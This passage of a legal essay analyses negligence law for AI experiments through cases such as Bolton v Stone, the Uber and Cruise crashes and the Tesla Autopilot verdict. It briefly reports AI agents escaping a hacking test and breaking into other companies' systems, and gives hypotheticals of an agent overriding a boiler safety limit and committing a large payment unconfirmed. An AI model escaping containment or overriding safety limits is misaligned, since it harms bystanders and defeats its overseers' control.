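Some judges have avoided this problem by focusing on the size of the risk. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball struck Bessie Stone as she stood outside her house. The ball had cleared a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch and had travelled almost 100 yards. Lord Porter thought about six balls had landed in the road in 38 years. The House of Lords decided that the cricket club had not been negligent, because the chance of an injury was so small.

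Lord Reid thought the case was close to the borderline. His test was whether a reasonable person thinking about safety would have judged the risk too small to need any precaution. According to the student guide Casebriefs, he considered how serious an injury might be but not how difficult it would be to prevent.

On this non-economic reading of reasonable care, a company may not expose strangers to a substantial risk just because removing it would be expensive. Lord Reid might well have thought a 2% chance of a $10 million breach substantial. If so, the company would have to isolate its machines or cancel the test, even though it could go ahead under the Hand formula. But "substantial" is vague, and two judges could easily disagree about whether a 0.5% chance qualifies.

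Lord Reid later accepted that cost can matter when the risk is small. In the second case about the Sydney Harbour oil fire, *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)*, he wrote that a reasonable person would neglect a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. His two judgments are fairly consistent, since expense can excuse a company for leaving a small risk in place but not for creating a substantial one.

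English courts now weigh the available precautions more openly. In *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020), a cricket ball hit Phoebe Lewis in the eye as she walked through Battersea Park. The trial judge awarded her about £17,000 because the council had not put up a warning, but the High Court reversed that decision. The park had at least 10 million visits a year, its chief parks officer knew of no similar injury in the borough, and anyone on the path could see that adults were playing cricket. People outside an AI company cannot see a hacking test in progress and keep out of the way, so the company has less excuse for relying on them to protect themselves.

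The council also relied on the Compensation Act 2006, which lets English courts consider whether requiring a precaution would prevent a desirable activity. The judge did not think the Act was relevant to a missing warning. A developer could use it to defend a valuable safety evaluation, but only if the precaution would have stopped or damaged the evaluation.

### The precautionary principle

Neither Hand nor Lord Reid explains what to do when nobody knows how large the risk is. The precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental policy, was designed for this situation. It holds that serious but uncertain harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved the risk.

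The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, contains a weak form of the precautionary principle. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is compatible with the Hand formula, because the cost of precautions still matters.

Strong forms of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, as a group of scientists and campaigners proposed in the Wingspread Statement of 1998. The strictest form would forbid an AI experiment until the developer had shown it was safe.

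The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form but argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who applied the strong form would have to ban a hacking test because the model might escape. They would also have to ban releasing the model untested, because criminals might misuse it, and perhaps ban shelving it, because defenders might need it to find flaws before attackers do. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Dickinson cites a related complaint by the policy writer Adam Thierer that a "precautionary mindset" makes innovation less likely.

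Defenders of the principle have replied by narrowing it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner recommends choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only when there is no reliable way to estimate the probabilities, people have relatively little to gain from taking the risk, and the rejected options have unacceptable worst outcomes. He also excludes unrealistic dangers. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), adds a consistency requirement, under which no version of the principle can justify a precaution that it would also forbid.

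These replies largely answer the objection, and Sunstein himself supports a limited precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability is unknown. The narrower versions also give sensible results for AI experiments. They would forbid companies from running a realistic risk of catastrophe for publicity, but would often allow a safety evaluation with stronger containment.

### The lawsuits over particle colliders

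Courts have heard requests to stop experiments because of a tiny alleged chance of catastrophe. In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that the European physics laboratory CERN was about to switch on. They claimed it might create a black hole or another object that would destroy the Earth. Wagner had already tried and failed to stop a smaller collider in New York State.

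The American courts never decided whether the collider was safe. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), the judge dismissed the case because the US had paid for less than a tenth of the project and did not control it, so the environmental law the two men relied on did not apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because Wagner's speculative fear of future harm did not entitle him to sue. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request to stop the collider. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a separate complaint in 2010. It held that the person complaining must explain coherently how the experiment could cause the alleged disaster, however large that disaster would be.

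The German court's requirement is a sensible limit on the Hand formula. If L is the destruction of the world, even a tiny P makes P × L enormous, so anyone could block an experiment by imagining a bad enough outcome. A court can prevent this by requiring a plausible mechanism before it applies the formula.

CERN also had unusually good evidence of safety. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider can produce, and the Earth has survived. But *Probing the Improbable* (Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, 2010) explains that when an estimated risk is very small, a possible mistake in the safety argument can add much more risk than the estimate itself. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its reasoning is wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 chance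 of disaster if it is wrong. The possible mistake adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, 100 times the figure in the report.

AI developers should worry about this more than physicists, because they have no natural equivalent of cosmic rays to check their estimates against. People who want to stop an AI experiment also have better evidence of ordinary harm than Wagner had, since AI agents have already escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems. But if they allege that the experiment could cause human extinction, a federal court might still dismiss the claim as speculative. If they were right, nobody would be left to sue for negligence afterwards.

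### What other companies do

A court that cannot measure a risk can still consider how other companies handle it. Industry custom is useful evidence because it shows which precautions companies know about and find practical. Hand suggested in *Carroll Towing* that custom might settle whether a barge needs an attendant at night, but he had already explained the limits of custom as evidence in the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932).

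In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, with which its crew could have heard the forecast in time to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. Tugs did not generally carry radios at the time, but the court still found the owner of these two at fault. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) quotes Judge Learned Hand's explanation that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

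Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported cases about technology and found that following a standard almost never settles a claim, and that departing from one rarely proves fault by itself. They count custom as an informal standard. They also think AI is at an unusually early stage, with few stable practices for courts to consult, although written standards are multiplying.

For now, industry custom probably helps people suing over AI experiments more than it helps the companies. If most developers disconnect their hacking tests from the internet, a developer that doesn't will have to explain why. If none of them do, a jury can still decide that they all should have, especially if disconnecting would have been easy.

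### Comparing AI with people and other AI

In *Reasonable AI* (2025), Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would call an AI system negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for all the people and AI systems doing the same thing. He argues that comparing AI only with people would set too low a bar, because AI should outperform people at many tasks, and that comparing it only with other AI is often impossible because there are too few similar systems.

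For example, suppose people drive 900 million miles a year in a city and cause two injuries per million miles, while self-driving cars drive 100 million miles and cause one per million. The combined rate is 1.9 injuries per million miles. A new company whose cars cause 1.5 passes the test, although its cars are worse than the other self-driving cars. If self-driving cars later drive 900 million of the miles and people drive 100 million, the combined rate falls to 1.1 and the same company fails. Diamantis sees this rising standard as an advantage, and thinks his test would encourage companies to release an AI system only if it makes people safer overall.

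The test is much less suitable for experiments, because a company running one does not yet have a reliable accident record. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, self-driving cars would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that they were safer. For a hacking test, the right comparison is also unclear. Human security testers rarely break into the wrong company, but they work far more slowly than a large group of AI agents, so the result would depend on whether a court counted such break-ins per test or per hour.

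Judging a company by its overall record could also miss a careless decision. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis accepts that a company would owe nothing for a fatal malfunction if its cars caused fewer accidents than the current baseline. But if that company had switched off a cheap emergency brake that would have saved the victim, it would very likely be negligent under the Hand formula, which seems the better answer. Disputes over road tests of self-driving cars have often concerned a specific missing precaution like this.

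## Missing precautions in road tests of self-driving cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. After a 20-month investigation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the fullest official account of a company's AI test that killed a bystander. The report describes several precautions that Uber had dropped or never taken.

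### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The car was doing about 44 mph, just under the limit, when its radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Herzberg was then about 350 feet away, which left the car plenty of room to stop.

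The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and later briefly classified her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

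Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the software to pause for one second before braking hard, which gave the software time to check whether the danger was real or the operator time to take over. The software did not alert Vasquez when the pause began. By the time the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg, and Uber had programmed it not to brake hard if that would only soften a collision. The car sounded an alarm and began to slow down gently 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel just before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

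Vasquez looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the drive. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

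### The precautions and what they would have cost

Volvo builds the XC90 with a system that warns the driver and brakes automatically for pedestrians. Uber switched this system off whenever its own software was driving, because its radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-enacted the crash with a dummy and also found that a standard XC90 either avoided hitting it or slowed significantly.

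Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A new tablet made the recording easier, but the operator had to look away from the road to use it. Other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

The NTSB did not put a price on any precaution, so the costs below are rough estimates.

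| Precaution | What it might have changed | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Regular checks of the video of operators | Supervisors might have caught Vasquez on an earlier trip | Low: the cameras were already in the cars |
| An alarm when the operator looks away for several seconds | It would have sounded repeatedly during the drive | Low: Uber installed one after the crash |
| A lower top speed | Shorter stopping distance and a gentler impact | Low in money, but less useful test data |
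| Immediate hard braking, with no pause | Impact at perhaps 25 mph | Moderate: more false alarms |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Probably no collision | Moderate: new radar frequencies and work on the brakes |
| Software that expects jaywalkers and remembers their movements | Braking about four seconds before impact, in Uber's simulation | Moderate to high |
| A second operator | Someone else to notice Herzberg or the phone | High: another wage in every car |

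The video checks are the easiest to justify. Uber had 254 operators in Tempe, so watching 15 minutes of each operator's driving every week would have taken about 64 hours, less than two full-time jobs.

The Hand formula gives a less clear answer for the second operator. Suppose this person cost $30 an hour, the cars averaged 20 mph and a court valued a life at $10 million. The second operator would be worth the money if they prevented one death every 6.7 million miles. American drivers kill roughly one person every 100 million miles, so to justify the expense, Uber's cars with one operator would have had to be about 15 times as deadly as ordinary cars, or somewhat less if the calculation included injuries. That is plausible for a prototype not designed to account for jaywalkers, but not obvious.

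Uber's worry about false alarms was also reasonable. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves in the previous year and a half, and in 25 of them another driver had rear-ended the Uber. Unnecessary hard braking would probably have caused more of these. But a company that deliberately delays braking needs another way to stop the car, and Uber had switched off Volvo's system and left emergency stops to one person whom it rarely checked.

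### What Uber knew beforehand

Uber had strong reason to expect jaywalkers. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and it trained operators for such encounters.

Uber also knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 who had broken its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Managers usually watched the video only after someone had reported a possible violation, so the true number was probably higher. The company removed the second operator in the middle of this period. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times, and psychologists had known for decades that people are bad at monitoring reliable machines and get worse as the machines fail less often.

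Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed executives and company lawyers to warn that some operators did not seem properly vetted or trained and that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). He also wrote that Uber "shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles" (SiliconANGLE, 2018, *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash*).

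His figures are hard to reconcile with the 37 incidents in Uber's records, unless he was counting minor damage or cars that people were driving manually. The email is still strong evidence that Uber had notice, because it reached senior people and concerned the operators as well as the software. Uber probably couldn't have redesigned the software in five days, but it could have paused the tests or started checking the videos.

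The NTSB blamed an "inadequate safety culture" for Uber's failures, and its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". The self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager without experience in safety management. A poor safety culture is not itself a breach of duty, so a claimant would still have to identify a particular missing precaution. But the poor culture helps explain why nobody seems to have considered the combined effect of a braking delay, a disabled safety system and a single operator.

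### Who answered for Herzberg's death

*Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days, on terms that neither side revealed. As a result, no civil court decided whether the company had been negligent.

The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so Sheila Polk, the prosecutor in another Arizona county, decided whether to charge the company. Polk (2019) concluded in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", and gave no reasons. The letter is weak evidence that Uber was careful, because criminal negligence is much harder to prove than civil negligence.

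Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program and that the television show was playing on a different phone, on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber should share the blame. One of them said a crash was bound to happen with only one person in the car, but the prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

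Both sides had a point. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, discusses the case and asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Vasquez had more than an instant to respond, and Uber had forbidden her to use a phone. But Uber relied on a bored person's attention as its main safeguard.

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's failures as contributing factors. That ranking would have mattered little in a negligence suit, even if the family could have used the report in court. An accident can have several proximate causes, and Uber would probably have been liable for Vasquez's carelessness as well as its own. Uber's best hope would have been to reduce the damages, because Arizona cuts compensation in proportion to the injured person's share of the fault. Herzberg had crossed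 illegally in front of an approaching car, with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

### Cruise's crash and its false report

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car (Local News Matters, 2024). The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her more than 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

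The first impact is a poor basis for a negligence claim against Cruise, since another driver had thrown the pedestrian in front of the car. The dragging is a much better basis. The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, according to Fortune (2024). Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired, found that the software had also misjudged the locations of both the pedestrian and the car, and that a human driver would have done better.

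Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump, because a stationary car blocks traffic and may cause another crash. But after hitting a person, a driver would normally get out and look before moving the car. Cruise had removed the driver, so it needed another way to make that check. It could have programmed the car to stay where it was until the software or a remote employee had located the person. This would have blocked traffic for a few minutes, which is trivial compared with the risk of crushing someone.

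Cruise's punishments mostly concerned what it told regulators after the crash. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, employees did not mention the dragging in a video call the next morning with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. They tried to show a video of it, but that part did not play. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging. Employees gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but Cruise did not correct the written account in its next report, ten days after the crash.

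Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and in January 2024 the firm said the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators (ITS International, *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*). Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, pointed out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation, an admission that deserves more weight than the law firm's finding.

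Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and run a safety compliance programme. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the three-year agreement. NHTSA separately fined the company $1.5 million for leaving out details of the crash, according to the radio station KSFO. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the company failed to disclose the dragging. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff.

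None of these penalties is a finding that Cruise drove negligently. The false report could not have caused the woman's injuries, because it came after them. But if another Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian before the suspension, that person could have argued that an honest report would have taken the cars off the road sooner.

### The verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

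Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot's control of the speed. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* still assigned 33% of the responsibility to the company. In August 2025, the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, Claims Journal reported. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

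The jury considered product liability claims rather than an ordinary negligence claim. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not adequately warned of its dangers. But Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, so awarding them suggests that the jurors thought Tesla had been far worse than careless.

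Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026, when several groups filed briefs supporting the company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to making carmakers liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry. The tug owner in *The T. J. Hooper* made a similar argument and lost, although that was a negligence case. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The limit would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensation.

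### Whether Tesla's customers are test subjects

Some critics say that a company that sells unfinished driver assistance is experimenting on its customers and everyone near them. The comparison with Uber makes this look fairly persuasive. Vasquez had three weeks of training and a camera pointed at her, and could lose her job for using a phone. A Tesla owner supervises the car in a similar way, but without pay or that training. Uber's software also engaged only on roads the company had already mapped, whereas Autopilot in 2019 worked on many roads Tesla had not designed it for.

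The NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to the death of a Tesla driver in Williston, Florida, in 2016. Almost two years before the Key Largo crash, it asked six manufacturers to make their cars better at detecting inattentive drivers. It has also noted that names such as Autopilot can add to public confusion about what a car can do.

But these warnings also weaken the claim that Autopilot was an experiment. If Tesla already knew that drivers trusted Autopilot too much, it was selling a product with a known danger, which is a simpler and probably more serious accusation. The word "experiment" fits better when a company releases a new driving feature without knowing how often it will fail and uses customers' trips to find out.

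McGee had chosen the car and knew he was supposed to watch the road. Benavides Leon and Angulo had not agreed to the risk, but neither have people hit by ordinary drivers. Benavides Leon and Angulo have a stronger complaint than those people if the system makes driving more dangerous than usual, or if the company could easily have made it safer. A software limit on where Autopilot can operate would have been cheap to build, although some customers would have disliked it.

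### The argument that delay costs lives

Companies reply that caution also leads to deaths. The NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people died on American highways in 2018, and that the large majority of such deaths can be directly linked to human error. If driverless cars could eventually prevent 10,000 deaths a year, delaying them by a month would result in more than 800 additional deaths. Preventing those deaths requires testing the cars on real roads at some point.

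Evidence for the benefits of self-driving cars has become much stronger since Herzberg's death. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, studied the 56.7 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. They found about 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than expected from human drivers in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

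Waymo has an interest in these figures. They also depend on estimates of how often human drivers crash, which are uncertain because many minor crashes go unreported. Its cars operated in selected cities, mostly in good weather, and have driven too few miles to show much about deaths alone. Above all, the results come from one company's mature system, so they cannot show that an early prototype or another company's cars would be equally safe. Driver assistance such as Autopilot needs separate evidence because its safety depends on how well the owner supervises it.

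Even if the benefits are as large as Waymo's figures suggest, they justify skipping a precaution only if taking it would have delayed them significantly. Watching videos of Uber's operators would have caused almost no delay. Restoring Volvo's emergency braking might have taken months, but Uber could have kept testing in the meantime with two people in each car, at lower speeds.

The crash delayed Uber far more. The company stopped all its road tests for nine months. In November 2019, 20 months after Herzberg's death, it was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car.

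## Proving fault, cause and damage

In the year before Elaine Herzberg's death, Uber caught 18 of its test operators breaking its phone policy. Their trips also endangered other people on the road, but nobody could have sued for negligence over a trip that ended safely. A company whose careless experiment does cause harm may also escape liability if the victim lost only money or cannot show that more care would have made a difference.

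### Losses that negligence law leaves out

A company that pays nothing for near misses can still have enough reason to be careful. Suppose one careless test in 100 causes $10 million of harm, and a $50,000 precaution for each test would prevent it. If the company must pay for all the harm, each careless test costs it $100,000 on average, so taking the precaution is cheaper. But if victims recover only 30% of their losses, that average falls to $30,000, and skipping the precaution is cheaper.

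Victims may recover so little partly because of the rule against compensating purely economic loss. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller, and the firm that had chartered the ship lost the use of it for two weeks. The US Supreme Court refused the firm compensation because the propeller belonged to someone else. Similarly, if an escaped AI agent wrecked a hosting company's servers, the company could claim for the servers and its lost business, but the thousands of customers whose websites went down probably could not claim. The rule stops one mistake from producing an almost unlimited number of claims, but it could also leave the most widespread harm from an experiment largely uncompensated.

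Damage is even harder to prove when an intrusion breaks nothing. Ramakrishnan cites *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which a former employee sent emails criticising Intel to thousands of its workers, and Intel staff spent time trying to block the emails. California's highest court rejected Intel's trespass claim because the emails had not damaged its computers or interfered with how they worked. An agent that takes control of a server arguably does interfere with it. California's computer crime law also lets an owner recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, but only from someone who broke in knowingly.

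### Victims who would rather not sue

Hugging Face asked OpenAI for help instead of damages. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for people building cybersecurity tools, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). A negligence claim over copied data and repair work would probably have been worth far less. It would also have given OpenAI's lawyers a reason to examine Hugging Face's own security, since any carelessness could have reduced the award.

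The legal charity LASST sued instead, although the agents had not attacked it. It argues that OpenAI's practices diverted its work and resources to responding to the incident (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). A negligence claim for that loss would be hopeless. But in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's highest court accepted that an organisation can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if it has spent staff time countering a threat to its mission. Private claimants cannot win damages under that law, so even if LASST succeeds, the court will not put a monetary value on the harm to Hugging Face.

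### Whether more care would have helped

The but-for test applies to the missing precaution, not to the experiment as a whole. Herzberg would have lived if Uber had never tested cars in Tempe, but her family would have had to show that a particular precaution would have saved her. This can be harder to show for a cheap precaution, even though its cost is easier to justify. Checking the operators' videos would have been cheap, but it would have saved Herzberg only if a manager had happened to see Rafaela Vasquez using her phone on an earlier trip and stopped her from doing it again. Volvo's emergency braking would have cost more but would probably have prevented the crash.

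Weil argues that this requirement will defeat many claims against AI developers. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice and its developer had skipped a safety test. Someone injured by following the advice must show that the test would have revealed the flaw, that the developer would then have fixed it, and that the fix would have prevented the injury. Even if these steps are likely, with chances of 80%, 80% and 75%, each assuming the one before, the chance of all three is only 48%. The claim then fails on a strict balance of probabilities.

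Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules when strict proof would be unfair. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a hospital's mistake led Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Her husband could not prove directly that a normal dose would have been harmless. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. An escape from a badly isolated test would fit this reasoning well. Calabresi's approach is unusually generous to claimants, but judges are often lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

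Sometimes a defendant's carelessness is the reason evidence is missing. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one. Nobody saw them drown. California's highest court made the motel's owners prove that their breach had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. By the same logic, a company that fails to monitor an AI test should not benefit from the evidence missing as a result.

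### Later acts by criminals and users

Even when a causal link is proven, a company may not be liable if someone else freely chose to do the harm. But under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a criminal's act does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless precisely because it made such a crime likely. A developer that carelessly omitted safeguards against hackers therefore cannot escape liability just because a hacker did the damage. The victim must still show that the model made a difference. This will get harder as free models acquire similar abilities, because the developer can argue that the hacker would have used one of those instead.

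Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court recognised an exception, under which a negligent defendant can be liable for causing a mental condition that leads to an uncontrollable impulse to suicide. English law is more generous to claimants. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a factory worker became severely depressed after a machine nearly killed him, and he took his own life six years after the accident. The House of Lords held his employer responsible for his death because the accident had caused the depression.

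Under the Californian approach, families suing over chatbots may have to prove that the chatbot caused or seriously worsened an illness, not just that it talked to someone who was already ill. The traditional rule seems ill-suited to cases where the chatbot encouraged the suicide, because preventing that death would have been one of the main reasons for taking more care, just as preventing attacks is the reason for having safeguards against hackers.

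### Dividing the damages

Several parties may share the fault. In a hypothetical case, a developer supplies an experimental agent to a company that sells smart heating systems. A householder tells the agent to warm the house as fast as possible and clicks past a warning. The agent overrides a safety limit and the boiler explodes, injuring a neighbour. The neighbour's damages are $400,000 for medical bills and lost earnings and $600,000 for pain and suffering. The jury assigns 50% of the fault to the developer for poor testing, 30% to the heating company for letting the agent control the safety limit, and 20% to the householder.

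If each pays only its own share, the developer owes $500,000, the heating company $300,000 and the householder $200,000. If the householder had no money or insurance, the neighbour would be left $200,000 short. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full $1 million from the developer, which would then have to pursue the others for their shares. California applies joint liability to financial losses and separate shares to pain and suffering, so she would lose only the householder's $120,000 share of the pain and suffering damages and recover $880,000.

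If the explosion had injured the householder instead, with the same losses, his 20% share of the fault would reduce his award to $800,000. If the jury had put 60% of the fault on him, he would still get $400,000 in California but nothing in Florida, which bars most negligence claims by people who are more than half to blame for their own injuries.

Juries have little guidance on how to choose such percentages. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes relying mainly on the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions and approvals and all the agent's actions. One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. A court would check whether the payment served his goal, whether he had allowed the agent to make it,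 and whether the agent had asked him to confirm it. If the agent had no spending cap or confirmation step, the developer or deployer might be liable. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to sign contracts, he would share the fault. Yao doesn't suggest percentages, so a jury would still have to choose them.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes mapping all the people and AI systems involved as a causal graph. It would treat an agent's pursuit of goals as a proxy for human intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care. The safety features seem the most useful proxy because people chose them. An agent's goals are poor evidence of its developer's intent, since training can produce goals that nobody wanted.

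These proposals matter less for internal tests, where the developer is also the deployer and the user. Logs from these tests are mainly useful for showing whether the company was careless.

### Inferring carelessness from the accident

In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not say what the warehouse's staff had done wrong, but the court allowed his claim because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless. Lawyers call this kind of inference *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

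Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, applies the same idea to AI. Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone, without examining the car's data. The example is persuasive because stopping at red lights is a basic requirement of driving.

Inferring carelessness from an accident is less reliable for a new kind of experiment. Suppose 10% of companies run a certain test carelessly. If an agent escapes from 5% of careless tests and 0.1% of careful ones, about 85% of escapes come from careless companies, so an escape is good evidence of carelessness. But if agents escape from 2% of careful tests instead of 0.1%, only about 22% of escapes come from careless companies. For most tests of new models, nobody knows which of these escape rates is closer to the truth.

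Ramakrishnan proposes a more specific rule, which he calls a behavioural malfunction doctrine. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the claimant could take the case to a jury without any other evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could find for the claimant, but would not have to. He offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. One covers behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it, and the other covers behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that urged its user to commit suicide would meet both definitions. He also mentions a stronger version, in which the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

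The doctrine would help claimants who cannot find an expert. Many people qualified to criticise a frontier developer used to work for one and may still own its shares, or they depend on one for access to its models. Product liability law in many states already has a similar rule for products that obviously malfunction.

One objection is that Ramakrishnan's doctrine amounts to strict liability, because jurors who have just heard that a chatbot encouraged a child to kill himself may not listen carefully to evidence about the developer's testing. Ramakrishnan accepts that the doctrine would bring negligence closer to strict liability in practice, and he describes the developer's remaining chance of escaping liability as "meaningful (albeit small)". He also concedes that claimants would have less reason to investigate what the company did wrong, although the prospect of punitive damages would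 still give them some.

The objection is strong against the version that reverses the burden of proof, but weaker against the milder version. Under the milder version, the claimant must still persuade the jury that the developer was careless, and a developer with good records of its testing can use them in response. The doctrine also deals only with breach. If an agent broke into a stranger's computers during a test, the break-in would probably count as a malfunction, but a victim who had lost only money would also need the wider duty of care that Ramakrishnan proposes.

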